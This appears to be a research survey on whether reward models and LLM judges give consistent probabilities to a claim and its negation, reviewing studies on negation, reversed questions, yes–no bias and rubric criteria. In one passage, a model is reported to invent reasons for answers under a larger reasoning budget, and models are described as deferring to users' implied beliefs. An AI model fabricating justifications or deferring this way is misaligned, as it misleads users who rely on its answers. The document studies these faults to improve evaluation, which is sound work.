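No published study appears to have given a text reward model a claim and its negation and compared the scores. The test would need only four scores per claim, and the usual training method does not ensure that a model would pass it. The closest evidence comes from image reward models scored on negated prompts and from an experiment that scored every possible one-word answer to questions about the best and the worst thing ever.

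### What the Bradley–Terry formula guarantees

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that $A$ beats $B$ as $\sigma(r(q,A) - r(q,B))$. This probability and the probability that $B$ beats $A$ sum to one even if the model scores responses arbitrarily. The formula also rules out cycles. If $A$ scores one point more than $B$, and $B$ scores two points more than $C$, then $A$ must score three points more than $C$.

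Both guarantees cover only responses to the same prompt. For each prompt in the training data, with chosen response $A$ and rejected response $B$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(q,A) - r(q,B)\big)$$

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, prove that adding a constant to every score under one prompt leaves the pairwise training loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine the constant. They used six reward models to score responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which the average human rating hardly differs between prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in each model's scores.

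Subtracting two scores under the same prompt removes any constant they share, but it doesn't compare scores across prompts. The loss for "Is the claim supported?" includes no scores from "Is the claim not supported?", and vice versa. Any agreement between the scores for the two questions has to come from what the model has learned about language in general.

### The yes-minus-no test

Let $m$ be the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" when the prompt asks about a claim, and $\bar{m}$ the same margin when it asks about the negation. The probabilities that "yes" beats "no" are then $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(\bar{m})$, and they sum to one exactly when

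$$\bar{m} = -m$$

A consistent model's two margins therefore have opposite signs and equal sizes. Their sum, $m + \bar{m}$, is the log-odds gap. If both margins are positive, the model accepts both statements, and the pair counts toward the same-side rate.

The scores in this example are invented.

| Prompt | "Yes" | "No" | Margin | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that the claim is supported? | 2.1 | 0.7 | +1.4 | 0.80 |
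| Is it true that the claim is not supported? | −3.0 | −3.3 | +0.3 | 0.57 |

The probabilities sum to about 1.38, and the model prefers "yes" both times. The score for "yes" drops from 2.1 to −3.0, but most of this change comes from the prompt's constant, since the score for "no" also drops by 4.0. Looked at alone, the drop in the "yes" score could be mistaken for good handling of the negation. Half the sum of the margins, 0.85, measures the lean toward "yes", and half their difference, 0.55, measures how much the model's preference depends on which statement it is asked about. The model fails because the first is larger than the second.

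The margin did move in the right direction, from 1.4 to 0.3, and that shift is a separate result from whether the model ranks the answers correctly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) makes this distinction for ordinary language models. Llama-3.1 put the right answer above the wrong one on only 50.5% of negated prompts, yet across the dataset, negation still shifted the models' preferences in a consistent direction. A reward model that responded to "not" but still misranked answers would need a different repair from one that ignored the word.

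Tests of negation in reward models can also use paraphrases as a control. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model's margin changes, and whether its preference flips, when a response's formatting, length or tone is edited but its content is not. An experimenter could compute the same two measures after paraphrasing or negating the question. The preference should stay the same after a paraphrase and flip after a negation.

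Another control is to replace "yes" and "no" with "The claim is supported" and "The claim is not supported". The right response is then the same for both questions, so the margin should keep its sign. A model that ignored the question would pass this version and fail the yes–no version on every pair. Such a model is plausible because *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that removing the question from math problems barely changed which solutions reward models picked, although pairing solutions with the wrong questions disrupted their choices more. Full sentences also look more like the responses in a reward model's training data than a bare "yes" does.

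The test can also be applied to the criteria a reward model uses. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that takes its criteria as text, so an experimenter could ask it to favor the more formal response, then the less formal one, and check whether the ranking reverses.

### Image reward models and negated prompts

An image reward model scores how well a picture suits a text prompt. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) compared three such models with human judgments on 600 generated images. Some prompts made positive statements, such as "a red cup", and others negated ones, such as "a non-red cup". Three people checked whether each requested object was present and whether each statement held. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the model ranks images in the same order as people, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when reversed.

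| | One positive statement | One negated statement | Two positive | Two negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| PickScore | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| HPSv2 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| One person compared with the other two | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Agreement was lower on negated prompts than on positive ones in all six comparisons. Each figure is based on only 70 to 90 images, with a typical margin of error of about ±0.16, so the individual drops are imprecise, but the pattern is fairly convincing. Unclear human labels can't explain the drops, because people agreed with each other slightly more on the negated prompts.

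A tau near zero is compatible with a model ignoring "non-", even though such a model might be expected to put red cups at the top. The human score also gives credit for including the cup at all, which the model could still recognize, so its ranking need not be the exact reverse of the human one. The models are also meant to predict which image people will like, not to check every word of the prompt.

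These results don't measure complementarity, because the positive and negated prompts came with different images. Elfatairy and colleagues ran a complement-pair test on eight vision-language models used as judges, asking about the same image in both positive and negated form. The average absolute gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.59. An equivalent test for a reward model would score each of two images under both "a red cup" and "a non-red cup".

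### Every token as the best and worst thing ever

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten open text reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, in January 2025, and the tenth was the leading 2-billion-parameter model. All ten were built on Google's Gemma 2 or a version of Meta's Llama 3.

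The researchers gave each reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. There were about 256,000 replies for the Gemma models and 128,000 for the Llama models, including word fragments, computer code and emoji. The researchers then repeated the test with "best" and with "worst" in place of "greatest".

Most tokens are useless as answers, and every model scored a few tokens far above the rest for "greatest". One Gemma model scored variants of "love" highest, while a Llama model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest.

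The scale of the scores also varied widely between models, with a variance of about 12 for one Gemma model and below 0.001 for ArmoRM, a Llama model trained on ratings. The Bradley–Terry formula would turn almost all of ArmoRM's preferences into probabilities near 0.5, so the gap in a yes-minus-no test would be tiny even if every margin had the wrong sign. It is safer to compare models like these by the signs of their margins.

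Christian and colleagues examined how the scores varied with emotional tone, using a list of words that experts had rated from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). For each model and prompt, they fitted one line to the positive words and another to the negative words. A steeper line means that the score changes more for the same change in tone.

| Prompt | Words with higher scores | Words with the steeper line, on average | Models with this pattern |
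|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | Positive | Positive | 8 of 10 |
| Best thing ever | Positive | Positive | 9 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | Negative | Negative | 5 of 10 |

On average, the models distinguished most sharply among words that suited the question. The reversal was less reliable for "worst", which might indicate a lingering bias toward positive words. But the difference between nine and five could be due to chance, since there were only ten models and several came from the same developers.

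Christian and colleagues also summed each token's scores for "best" and "worst". The highest totals went mostly to noncommittal replies, such as "depends", "subjective", "disputed", "opinion" and "impossible". The lowest totals went to fragments of code, profanity, slurs and names for groups of people, including "Jews", "Africans" and "homosexual".

A token can have a high total because it scored very well on just one of the two questions. "LOVE" has a total near the top for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but it also ranks near the top when the score for "worst" is subtracted from the score for "best". Its total is probably high because its score for "best" is so high.

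### Is "worst" the opposite of "best"?

Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models do not treat "best" as simply the inverse of "worst". This is true of the scores, but it isn't a fault, because a score measures how well a reply fits the question, and a reply can fit both questions or neither. "It depends" is a reasonable reply to both "What is the best thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?", while a piece of code such as ".assertFalse" fits neither. If a model exactly reversed its ranking, the worst answers to the first question would become the best answers to the second, and ".assertFalse" would score higher than "war" as the worst thing ever.

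The ranking of ordinary words does largely reverse. When the researchers subtracted the "worst" scores from the "best" scores, "happiness", "joy" and "pizza" were among the highest, and "war", "death" and "cancer" were among the lowest.

The low scores for groups of people are harder to defend. "Jews" deserves a very low score as an answer to "worst thing ever". But the 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score for "greatest thing ever", above only a code fragment. How badly the word answers the question doesn't explain a score that low. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data, which would lower their scores whatever the question.

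Common words also tended to score higher whether the question asked for the "best" (in all ten models), the "greatest" (in eight) or the "worst" (in seven). After the researchers controlled for emotional tone, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". A preference for a word regardless of the question is the kind of bias that would make a model fail the yes-minus-no test, because it pushes both margins in the same direction.

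A fairer test of opposites would name two candidates in each prompt, such as "Which is better, peace or war?" and "Which is worse, peace or war?", and score "peace" and "war" as the replies. Unless the replies tie, the difference between their scores should change sign from one prompt to the other. This test would exclude noncommittal answers and code fragments, and any preference for the more common word would favor that word under both prompts.

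### Asking raters for the worse response

Developers usually ask raters which response is better. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, which would matter for a reward model meant to discourage harmful responses.

A comparison with human rankings offers some support. On the website EloEverything, visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The reward models' rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.19 for the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. Most models placed the Holocaust, which people ranked last, substantially higher. But the models' prompt asked for the "greatest" thing, and the website asked "Which do you rank higher?", so both questions were positive.

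The results for "worst" count against the suggestion that the raters' question made the models permanently less sensitive to bad things. If it had, the line for positive words should have stayed steeper under every prompt, but for "worst" the pattern reversed on average.

It's also unclear how the wording could have this effect. A consistent rater who calls $A$ better will call $B$ worse, and both answers give the reward model the same training example. The wording can matter only if it changes which response raters rank higher. Christian and colleagues describe one way it might, citing research on choices between a plain vacation and one with many attractions and many drawbacks. People tend to pick the second both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Raters might likewise pick a very helpful but somewhat dangerous response as both the better and the worse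 one, but they probably wouldn't do this with a plainly harmful response.

At least one developer has also asked people to choose the worse response. For the harmlessness data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people tried to provoke a chatbot and chose the more harmful of two replies. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the same procedure and a preference model trained on the choices, which gives more harmful replies lower scores. The first paper's researchers came to regret the method because choosing the more harmful reply steered the conversations in a harmful direction, which they believed made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommended mostly choosing the more beneficial reply instead.

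*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues for asking what is wrong with a response, because errors such as a false statement or a broken format are easier to check than overall quality. This differs from asking which of two responses is worse, and the argument doesn't show how either question would affect a reward model.

An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning raters to choose either the better or the worse response from the same fixed pairs, so that their choices don't change the conversations. If the two groups' choices almost never imply different winners, the wording can't have much effect on training. Otherwise, the experimenters could train a reward model on each group's choices, starting from the same model, and compare the two reward models' accuracy on pairs of good responses, pairs of bad responses and pairs with one of each.

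Mixed pairs, with one harmful and one harmless response, matter most for safety because a harmful response needs to score below a harmless one, whatever its rank among other harmful responses. Each group would also need several training runs, because models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained with the same settings disagreed on 15% to 19% of the pairs.

### Positive and negative prompts across model families

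A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), used the same ten models but expanded the set of prompts from three to 54, half about good things and half about bad ones. The researchers compared how highly the Llama and Gemma models ranked words from two psychological dictionaries.

For positive prompts, the Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma models did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. Both differences reversed for negative prompts, as one would expect if each family valued one kind of word more. Words about care followed the same pattern.

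The Llama models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma models did for both kinds of prompt, while the Gemma models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher for both. This could be a preference for the topic regardless of the question, like the preference for common words. It could also be harmless if the word lists mix virtues with vices, because a model might reasonably rank "obedience" high among good things and "treason" high among bad ones. The study compares families of models, so it doesn't show whether any single model contradicts itself.

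The Llama and Gemma language models already showed the difference between achievement and relationships, including its reversal for negative prompts, before reward-model training. When the researchers trained their own reward models from the two families on identical data, the difference for "greatest thing ever" narrowed early and then leveled off. Closing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more.

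Reward models may inherit weaknesses with negation in the same way. Yoon and colleagues found that recent language models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, and a reward model built on one of them starts with whatever causes this inconsistency. Running the yes-minus-no test at intervals during training would show whether preference data removes the problem.

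## Results on judges and reversed choices

A reward model gives each of two responses a score. If the scores differ, the higher-scoring response counts as better and the other as worse, so no response can be both. An LLM judge that writes its verdict doesn't produce these scores. It answers "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?" as separate prompts and computes new probabilities for each, so it can name the same response both times.

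### Two questions and two orders

Position bias is a different fault, which *LLMs-as-Judges*, a 2024 survey, defines as favoring answers because of their position in the set. Evaluators check for it by swapping the two responses and asking the same question again. The table shows what four imaginary judges would answer when comparing responses X and Y.

| Judge | Better? X first | Better? Y first | Worse? X first | Worse? Y first |
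|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently prefers X | X | X | Y | Y |
| Prefers X but overlooks "worse" | X | X | X | X |
| Rates the first response higher | X | Y | Y | X |
| Always names the first response | X | Y | X | Y |

The judge that overlooks "worse" names X every time, so swapping the order of the responses doesn't expose it. Reversing the question in a fixed order doesn't expose the judge that rates the first response higher, because its two verdicts are consistent. An experimenter has to vary both the order and the question to tell these judges apart.

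LLM judges also contradict themselves when the question isn't reversed. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, the scores it gave responses separately disagreed with its direct comparisons for 23% of pairs. In 15% of the sets of responses they checked, its preferences were circular or its ties were inconsistent.

### Asking for the worse answer

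Song, Zheng and Luo (2025) compared the two questions directly in *GRP*. Their method, Goal-Reversed Prompting, asks the judge for the worse answer and takes the other as the winner. They used JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better, and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2024. Each judge wrote its own answer before comparing the two candidates. The researchers gave it every pair in both orders and counted a judgment as correct only if both verdicts were right.

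The table gives the judges' accuracy at picking the better answer, then their accuracy at picking the worse one. GPT-4o wrote the answers in these 350 pairs.

| Subject | Pairs | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 61.0% → 68.2% | 57.8% → 56.5% | 59.7% → 63.0% |
| Reasoning | 98 | 56.1% → 61.2% | 52.0% → 59.2% | 62.2% → 66.3% |
| Mathematics | 56 | 73.2% → 71.4% | 71.4% → 76.8% | 60.7% → 76.8% |
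| Coding | 42 | 61.9% → 63.8% | 47.6% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 61.9% |
| All | 350 | 61.7% → 66.2% | 57.1% → 59.4% | 60.0% → 66.0% |

All three judges did better overall with "worse". Song and colleagues also found gains for all three with a shorter prompt (4.3 to 4.8 points) and on 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.7 to 6.0 points). That agreement is more convincing than any single difference, since some differences come from very few pairs. Gemini's overall gain in the table is eight pairs, and Claude's jump in mathematics is nine.

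The evidence for the finer patterns is weaker. Averaged over the three judges, the gains are concentrated in mathematics and reasoning, as Song and colleagues say, but GPT-4o gained most on knowledge and got slightly worse at mathematics. Song and colleagues also suggest that stronger judges benefit more, yet on the pairs written by Claude, Gemini gained 6.0 points and GPT-4o only 0.7.

A judge can score higher under this scoring rule just by depending less on the order, without getting more individual verdicts right. Suppose a judge gets 80% of its individual verdicts right. It gets both verdicts right on 60% of pairs if its errors in the two orders never fall on the same pair, and on 80% if they always do. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated less dependence on order from better judgment.

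Their results are averages, so they don't show how often a judge contradicted itself. Claude was right on 210 pairs when looking for the better answer and 231 when looking for the worse one, so its result could have changed on as few as 21 pairs or as many as 259. A changed result isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the scoring rule also counts ties and verdicts that depend on the order of the answers as wrong. Measuring contradictions would require comparing the two verdicts for each pair with the answers in the same order, which the researchers' saved outputs should allow.

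The labels in the prompt can also hide a misread question. A judge that picks A as worse has to write "B>A", so ">" means "better than" under both questions. A judge that ignored the word "worse" and ranked B above A would write the same label and get full credit. Asking for a bare "A" or "B" would catch this mistake.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many judges grade one response at a time by answering a yes-or-no question. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, a January 2026 study, gave 14 judges pairs of questions that differed only in whether the key term was positive or negative, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". A judge could answer "yes" to both questions in a pair. Some model families tended to agree, while others tended to reject.

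If a website moderates comments with a judge that answers "yes" too often, asking "Is this comment toxic?" will remove too many harmless comments, while asking "Is this comment non-toxic?" will let too many toxic ones through. A judge that answers "no" too often has the opposite effect, so a correction that suits one model could make another worse.

Negative wording can also make a judge less accurate. Besides the gaps between probabilities, Elfatairy and colleagues measured how well eight vision-language judges agreed with people about whether an image matched its prompt, using Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100. For a prompt such as "a non-wooden bench", they asked either "Is the bench wooden?", where the right answer is "no", or "Is the bench non-wooden?", where it is "yes".

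| Judge | Positive question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.7 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 69.5 | 52.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.0 | 50.2 |
| VQAScore | 49.9 | 48.6 |

The other three judges lost between 5.9 and 17.9 points. Individual people's agreement with the majority of the other two annotators was 65.6. Four judges exceeded that figure with positive questions, but only Qwen3-VL-32B did with negated ones, and barely. Using a larger model helped much more in the Qwen family than in the InternVL family.

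These figures probably understate the effect on a negated statement, because some of the 600 images came from prompts without negation and the questions about those images stayed the same.

### Rubric items that describe a fault

Graders increasingly work from rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, gives positive points for desired qualities and negative points for faults. One negative criterion is that the response discusses a section of the US tax code irrelevant to the question.

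When a judge marks a negative criterion as "true", the mark means that the response has the fault, but it's easy to misread as meaning that the response is good. The grading prompt in *RubricHub* (2026) includes examples meant to prevent this mistake. In one, a chatbot correctly warns a user that smoking is harmful, and the criterion describes a response that gets the facts wrong. The correct mark given in the prompt is "false", because the response was accurate.

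*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, devotes several paragraphs to the same point. Some of its negative criteria also mention what a good response would contain, and the prompt instructs the judge to use this only as background. The prompt ends by stating whether the item is a negative criterion.

The confusion could give a good response and a bad one the same score. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for stating the correct deadline and subtracts 5 for stating a wrong one. A correct response should get 5 and an incorrect one −5. A judge that marks the negative criterion "true" for the correct response and "false" for the incorrect one would give both a total of 0.

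The warnings show that rubric designers expect this mistake, but they don't show how often judges make it. A designer could find out by rewriting each negative criterion as its exact opposite, such as "is not overly verbose" for "is overly verbose", and grading the same responses again.

### A flipped question in a long conversation

To save money, some companies have a judge grade many items in one conversation, where its earlier answers can affect later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models on code, forum comments and meals, showing each item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers changed the model's usual verdict in 15% of cases. A history of mostly "no" had about 1.5 times the effect of a history of mostly "yes".

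Temkit then tested whether the word "no" or the idea of rejection was responsible. The original question about code was "Is this code production-ready?", where "no" meant rejection, and the flipped question was "Should this code be rejected?", where "no" meant approval. A history of "no" should have the larger effect under both questions if the word matters, but a history of "yes" should have the larger effect under the flipped question if rejection matters.

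| Model | Effect of "no" history divided by effect of "yes" history, original question | Flipped question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.11 | 0.98 |

GPT-4.1 Nano's ratio stayed above one, which hints that the effect comes from the word, while Llama's fell to about one, which hints that it comes from the idea. But with only 21 pieces of code per model, none of the four ratios differed significantly from one, and Temkit treats the result as exploratory.

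This experiment compares the influence of past answers under each question. It doesn't compare the verdicts on the same code, so it doesn't test whether the two answers are consistent. The questions also aren't exact opposites, because code that needs a small fix may be neither ready for production nor bad enough to reject.

The main result matters for anyone testing complement pairs, because a judge's first answer may influence its second if it sees the original and the negation in the same conversation. Even a balanced history of "yes" and "no" answers pushed the models toward "no", so shuffling the questions doesn't fully remove this effect. Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for each item.

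### Choosing and rejecting

People can also give the same answer to opposite questions. In *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993), Eldar Shafir described a custody case with one parent who was average in every respect and another who had both strong advantages and strong drawbacks. The second parent was picked by 64% of participants who were asked which parent should get custody, and by 55% of a separate group who were asked which parent should be denied it. If the groups were alike, at least 19% of people would pick that parent in answer to both questions.

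Shafir explained this by proposing that people look for reasons to choose when choosing and reasons to reject when rejecting, and that the second parent supplies more of both. The vacation example that Christian and colleagues used in their argument about human raters comes from the same paper.

Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and Compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with about 1,000 people. Two problems showed a similar effect, two showed the opposite and four showed none, so Shafir's result is a poor basis for expecting the same behavior from language models.

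Still, some models name the same option under opposite questions. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes. Each item describes two people without saying which one a question applies to, so the right answer is "unknown". Some questions are unfavorable, such as who was incompetent, and others are neutral or favorable. The bias score is positive when the answers follow the stereotype and negative when they go against it.

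On items about disability, Llama-3.2-3B scored +28.1 for unfavorable questions and −13.3 for favorable ones. The stereotyped answer is the person with a disability for unfavorable questions and the other person for favorable ones, so the scores suggest that the model leaned toward naming the person with a disability in both cases. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with scores of +27.3 and −6.3. A fairness test that used only favorable questions would have missed the stereotyping, or even suggested a bias in the other direction.

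Lim and colleagues also reversed yes-or-no decisions about people, so that the favorable answer changed from "yes" to "no". Gemma-3-12B favored non-binary people over men by 0.215 in log-odds under the original wording, but favored men by 0.247 under the reversed wording.

A general lean toward "yes" can't produce that switch if it adds the same amount to the log-odds of "yes" for every group, because it cancels when one group's result is subtracted from another's. The reversed wording must have affected the groups differently. For the same reason, a model with identical scores under both wordings could still answer "yes" far too often for every group, so this measure can't replace a test of complementarity.

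### Moral advice

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, examined two biases that can be confused with each other when a question is reversed: omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, and yes–no bias, a preference for one of those two words. The table gives made-up probabilities that a model answers "yes" to "Should I report my colleague?" and, separately, to "Should I keep quiet?" in a case where an unbiased model would have no preference.

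| Bias | "Should I report?" | "Should I keep quiet?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Toward inaction | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Toward "no" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Omission bias may make for bad advice, but it leaves the sum at one. Only the yes–no bias violates complementarity.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies by researchers who found that language models favor both inaction and the answer "no". In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 gave advice on 13 moral dilemmas, including whether to report wrongdoing at work, and endorsed inaction more often than a sample of 285 Americans. The second study reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and compared the models with 474 more people. The models again favored inaction and also favored "no", while people's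 answers stayed fairly stable. The third study found the same two biases in everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

GPT-4o may be an exception. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, Cheung and colleagues reported that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in the second study. Cheung told 404 Media that the yes–no bias was surprising because people don't show it.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong biases in both respects. The version without chatbot training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

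Whether answering "no" to both questions is a contradiction depends partly on what "should" means. If reporting a colleague is optional, it's reasonable to say that you don't have to report them and that you don't have to keep quiet. The exact opposite of "Should I report my colleague?" is "Is it acceptable not to report my colleague?" Most people seem to treat the two original questions as a choice between two actions, which would explain their stable answers. A model that reads "should" more strictly would look inconsistent in this test even though it isn't.

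Some reversals also change what happens if no one acts. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a paper on how people respond to moral dilemmas, discusses the case of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. In a modified version, the man is already falling, and his fall will save the five unless someone grabs his arm. Either the man or the five will die in both versions, but in the modified one, acting saves the man instead of sacrificing him, and doing nothing lets him die.

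A model that says "no" to pushing and "no" to grabbing favors the man's survival in the first version and his death in the second. This is evidence of omission bias, but not of inconsistent probabilities, because the cases differ. Many people believe that killing someone is worse than letting them die, and they could give both answers on principle. To test complementarity, the experimenter has to keep the available actions the same and change only the question. According to the earlier abstract, Cheung and colleagues' second study kept the physical action the same.

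Experiments that reverse a question also need to control for other changes in wording. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". If reversing a question also changes the labels or the order of the options, the model's advice could flip for reasons unrelated to "yes" and "no".

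### "Is X larger than Y?"

Factual comparisons avoid disputes about what "should" means. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" They filtered out ambiguous pairs and pairs in which both questions could have the same correct answer. No question needs the word "not", so misreading a negation can't explain contradictory answers.

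They tested 15 models, with ten answers to each question, and had each model reason step by step first. A pair counted as a failure if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- The model leaned toward "yes" or "no" by at least five points on all questions of that type, such as which film came out later.
- The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

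| Model | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.04% |

These percentages miss many contradictions and are not same-side rates. Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" to the first question nine times out of ten and wrongly answers "yes" to the second four times out of ten. Its accuracy is 90% on the first and 60% on the second, so the pair doesn't count as a failure. But if someone asked each question once, the model would give the same answer to both 42% of the time.

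Some failures were partly due to chance. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the failed pairs still met the criteria for failure.

The written reasoning shows how a model can give the same answer to a question and its reverse. Sometimes the model changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates, and sometimes it changed the standard for answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and answered "no" on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered "no", this time on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. It gave this second answer, which is wrong, in 126 of 200 attempts.

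More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed slightly more often with a reasoning limit of 64,000 tokens than with one of 1,024. It declined to answer some questions for lack of information under the lower limit, but invented reasons for an answer under the higher one. Most models failed slightly less often when they were allowed to answer "N/A".

Chatbot training also had a different effect here than in the moral dilemmas. Llama 3.1 70B without that training failed on 3.25% of pairs, while the instruction-trained Llama 3.3 70B failed on 2.09%.

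### Questions that imply a belief

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on legal, financial and medical cases. In one legal case, someone wants to sue a national chain but doesn't know which office to name. The questions included "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Each case came with about 63 yes-or-no questions, which differed in their wording, the answer they suggested and the reasons they gave for it.

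Average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was 52% to 61%. A model that always said "yes" would have scored 50%, because each suggested answer appeared in both plain and negated form. When the models had to choose among four options, they averaged 48% to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. They evidently knew more about the cases than their yes-or-no answers showed.

No model answered every yes-or-no question about any case correctly. This is unsurprising, because a model that was right 61% of the time, with independent errors, would almost never get 63 answers in a row right. Separating the questions by correct answer is more informative. Mistral 7B correctly answered all the questions whose answer was "yes" in 31% of cases, but all those whose answer was "no" in 0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 19% and 0.3%. The two Phi models did slightly better on the "no" questions.

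The negated wording, "This is not a courts question, correct?", implies that the user believes it isn't one, whereas "Is this a courts question?" implies no belief. A model that agrees with the negated wording may be deferring to the user instead of misreading the negation.

Some deference to users can be coherent. Suppose a model considers a claim 50% likely and thinks users are right 60% of the time, whichever side they take. It should then give the claim a probability of 0.6 when one user asserts it, and give the negation a probability of 0.6 when another user denies the claim. These probabilities sum to 1.2, but they don't contradict each other because each takes account of a different user's opinion.

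Kim and colleagues also used "This is a courts question, correct?" as a paraphrase of the plain question. The user is equally assertive in this paraphrase and the negated version, but still asserts opposite things. A test of complementarity needs a question that gives no hint of what the user believes, such as "Is it true that this is not a courts question?"

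## Finding the cause

A gap between how a model treats a claim and how it treats the negation can have several causes, which need different fixes. The way the gap varies with the model's confidence often helps distinguish these causes, but the average gap rarely does.

Suppose a model has a coherent probability for each claim, but something distorts its answers. The table compares a model that ignores the word "not" with one that adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question.

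| Coherent probability of the claim | Signed gap if the model overlooks "not" | Signed gap if the model leans toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 + 0.90 − 1 = +0.80 | 0.96 + 0.23 − 1 = +0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0 | 0.73 + 0.73 − 1 = +0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 1 = −0.80 | 0.23 + 0.96 − 1 = +0.19 |

When a model overlooks "not", the probabilities it gives a claim and its negation can sum to more or less than 1, and the error is largest when the model is confident. A lean toward "yes" always makes the sum too high, especially when the model is unsure. On the log-odds scale, this lean produces the same gap of 2 for every pair.

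### Missing the word "not"

The best-known evidence that models miss negations comes from *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019), which tested BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Both sizes of BERT rated "bird" above "tree" as the next word after "A robin is a", and also after "A robin is not a". Across all 18 nouns in the test, they made the right choice in every affirmative sentence and the wrong choice in every negated one.

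That doesn't prove that BERT ignored the word. Hardly anyone writes "A robin is not a tree", so even a model that understood the sentence might not predict it. Ettinger also tried a few sentences that people would more naturally say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The larger BERT preferred the true ending for every negated sentence of this kind. Ettinger attributes this to such statements being more common in the training data.

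Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found that larger versions of GPT-Neo, an open model, were more likely than smaller ones to complete sentences like "Ibuprofen isn't a type of" with a wrong word such as "medicine". Errors became much more common when the prompt began with the positive version of the sentence, because the models tended to repeat its ending. On reasoning tasks with negation, only models trained to follow instructions did better than chance.

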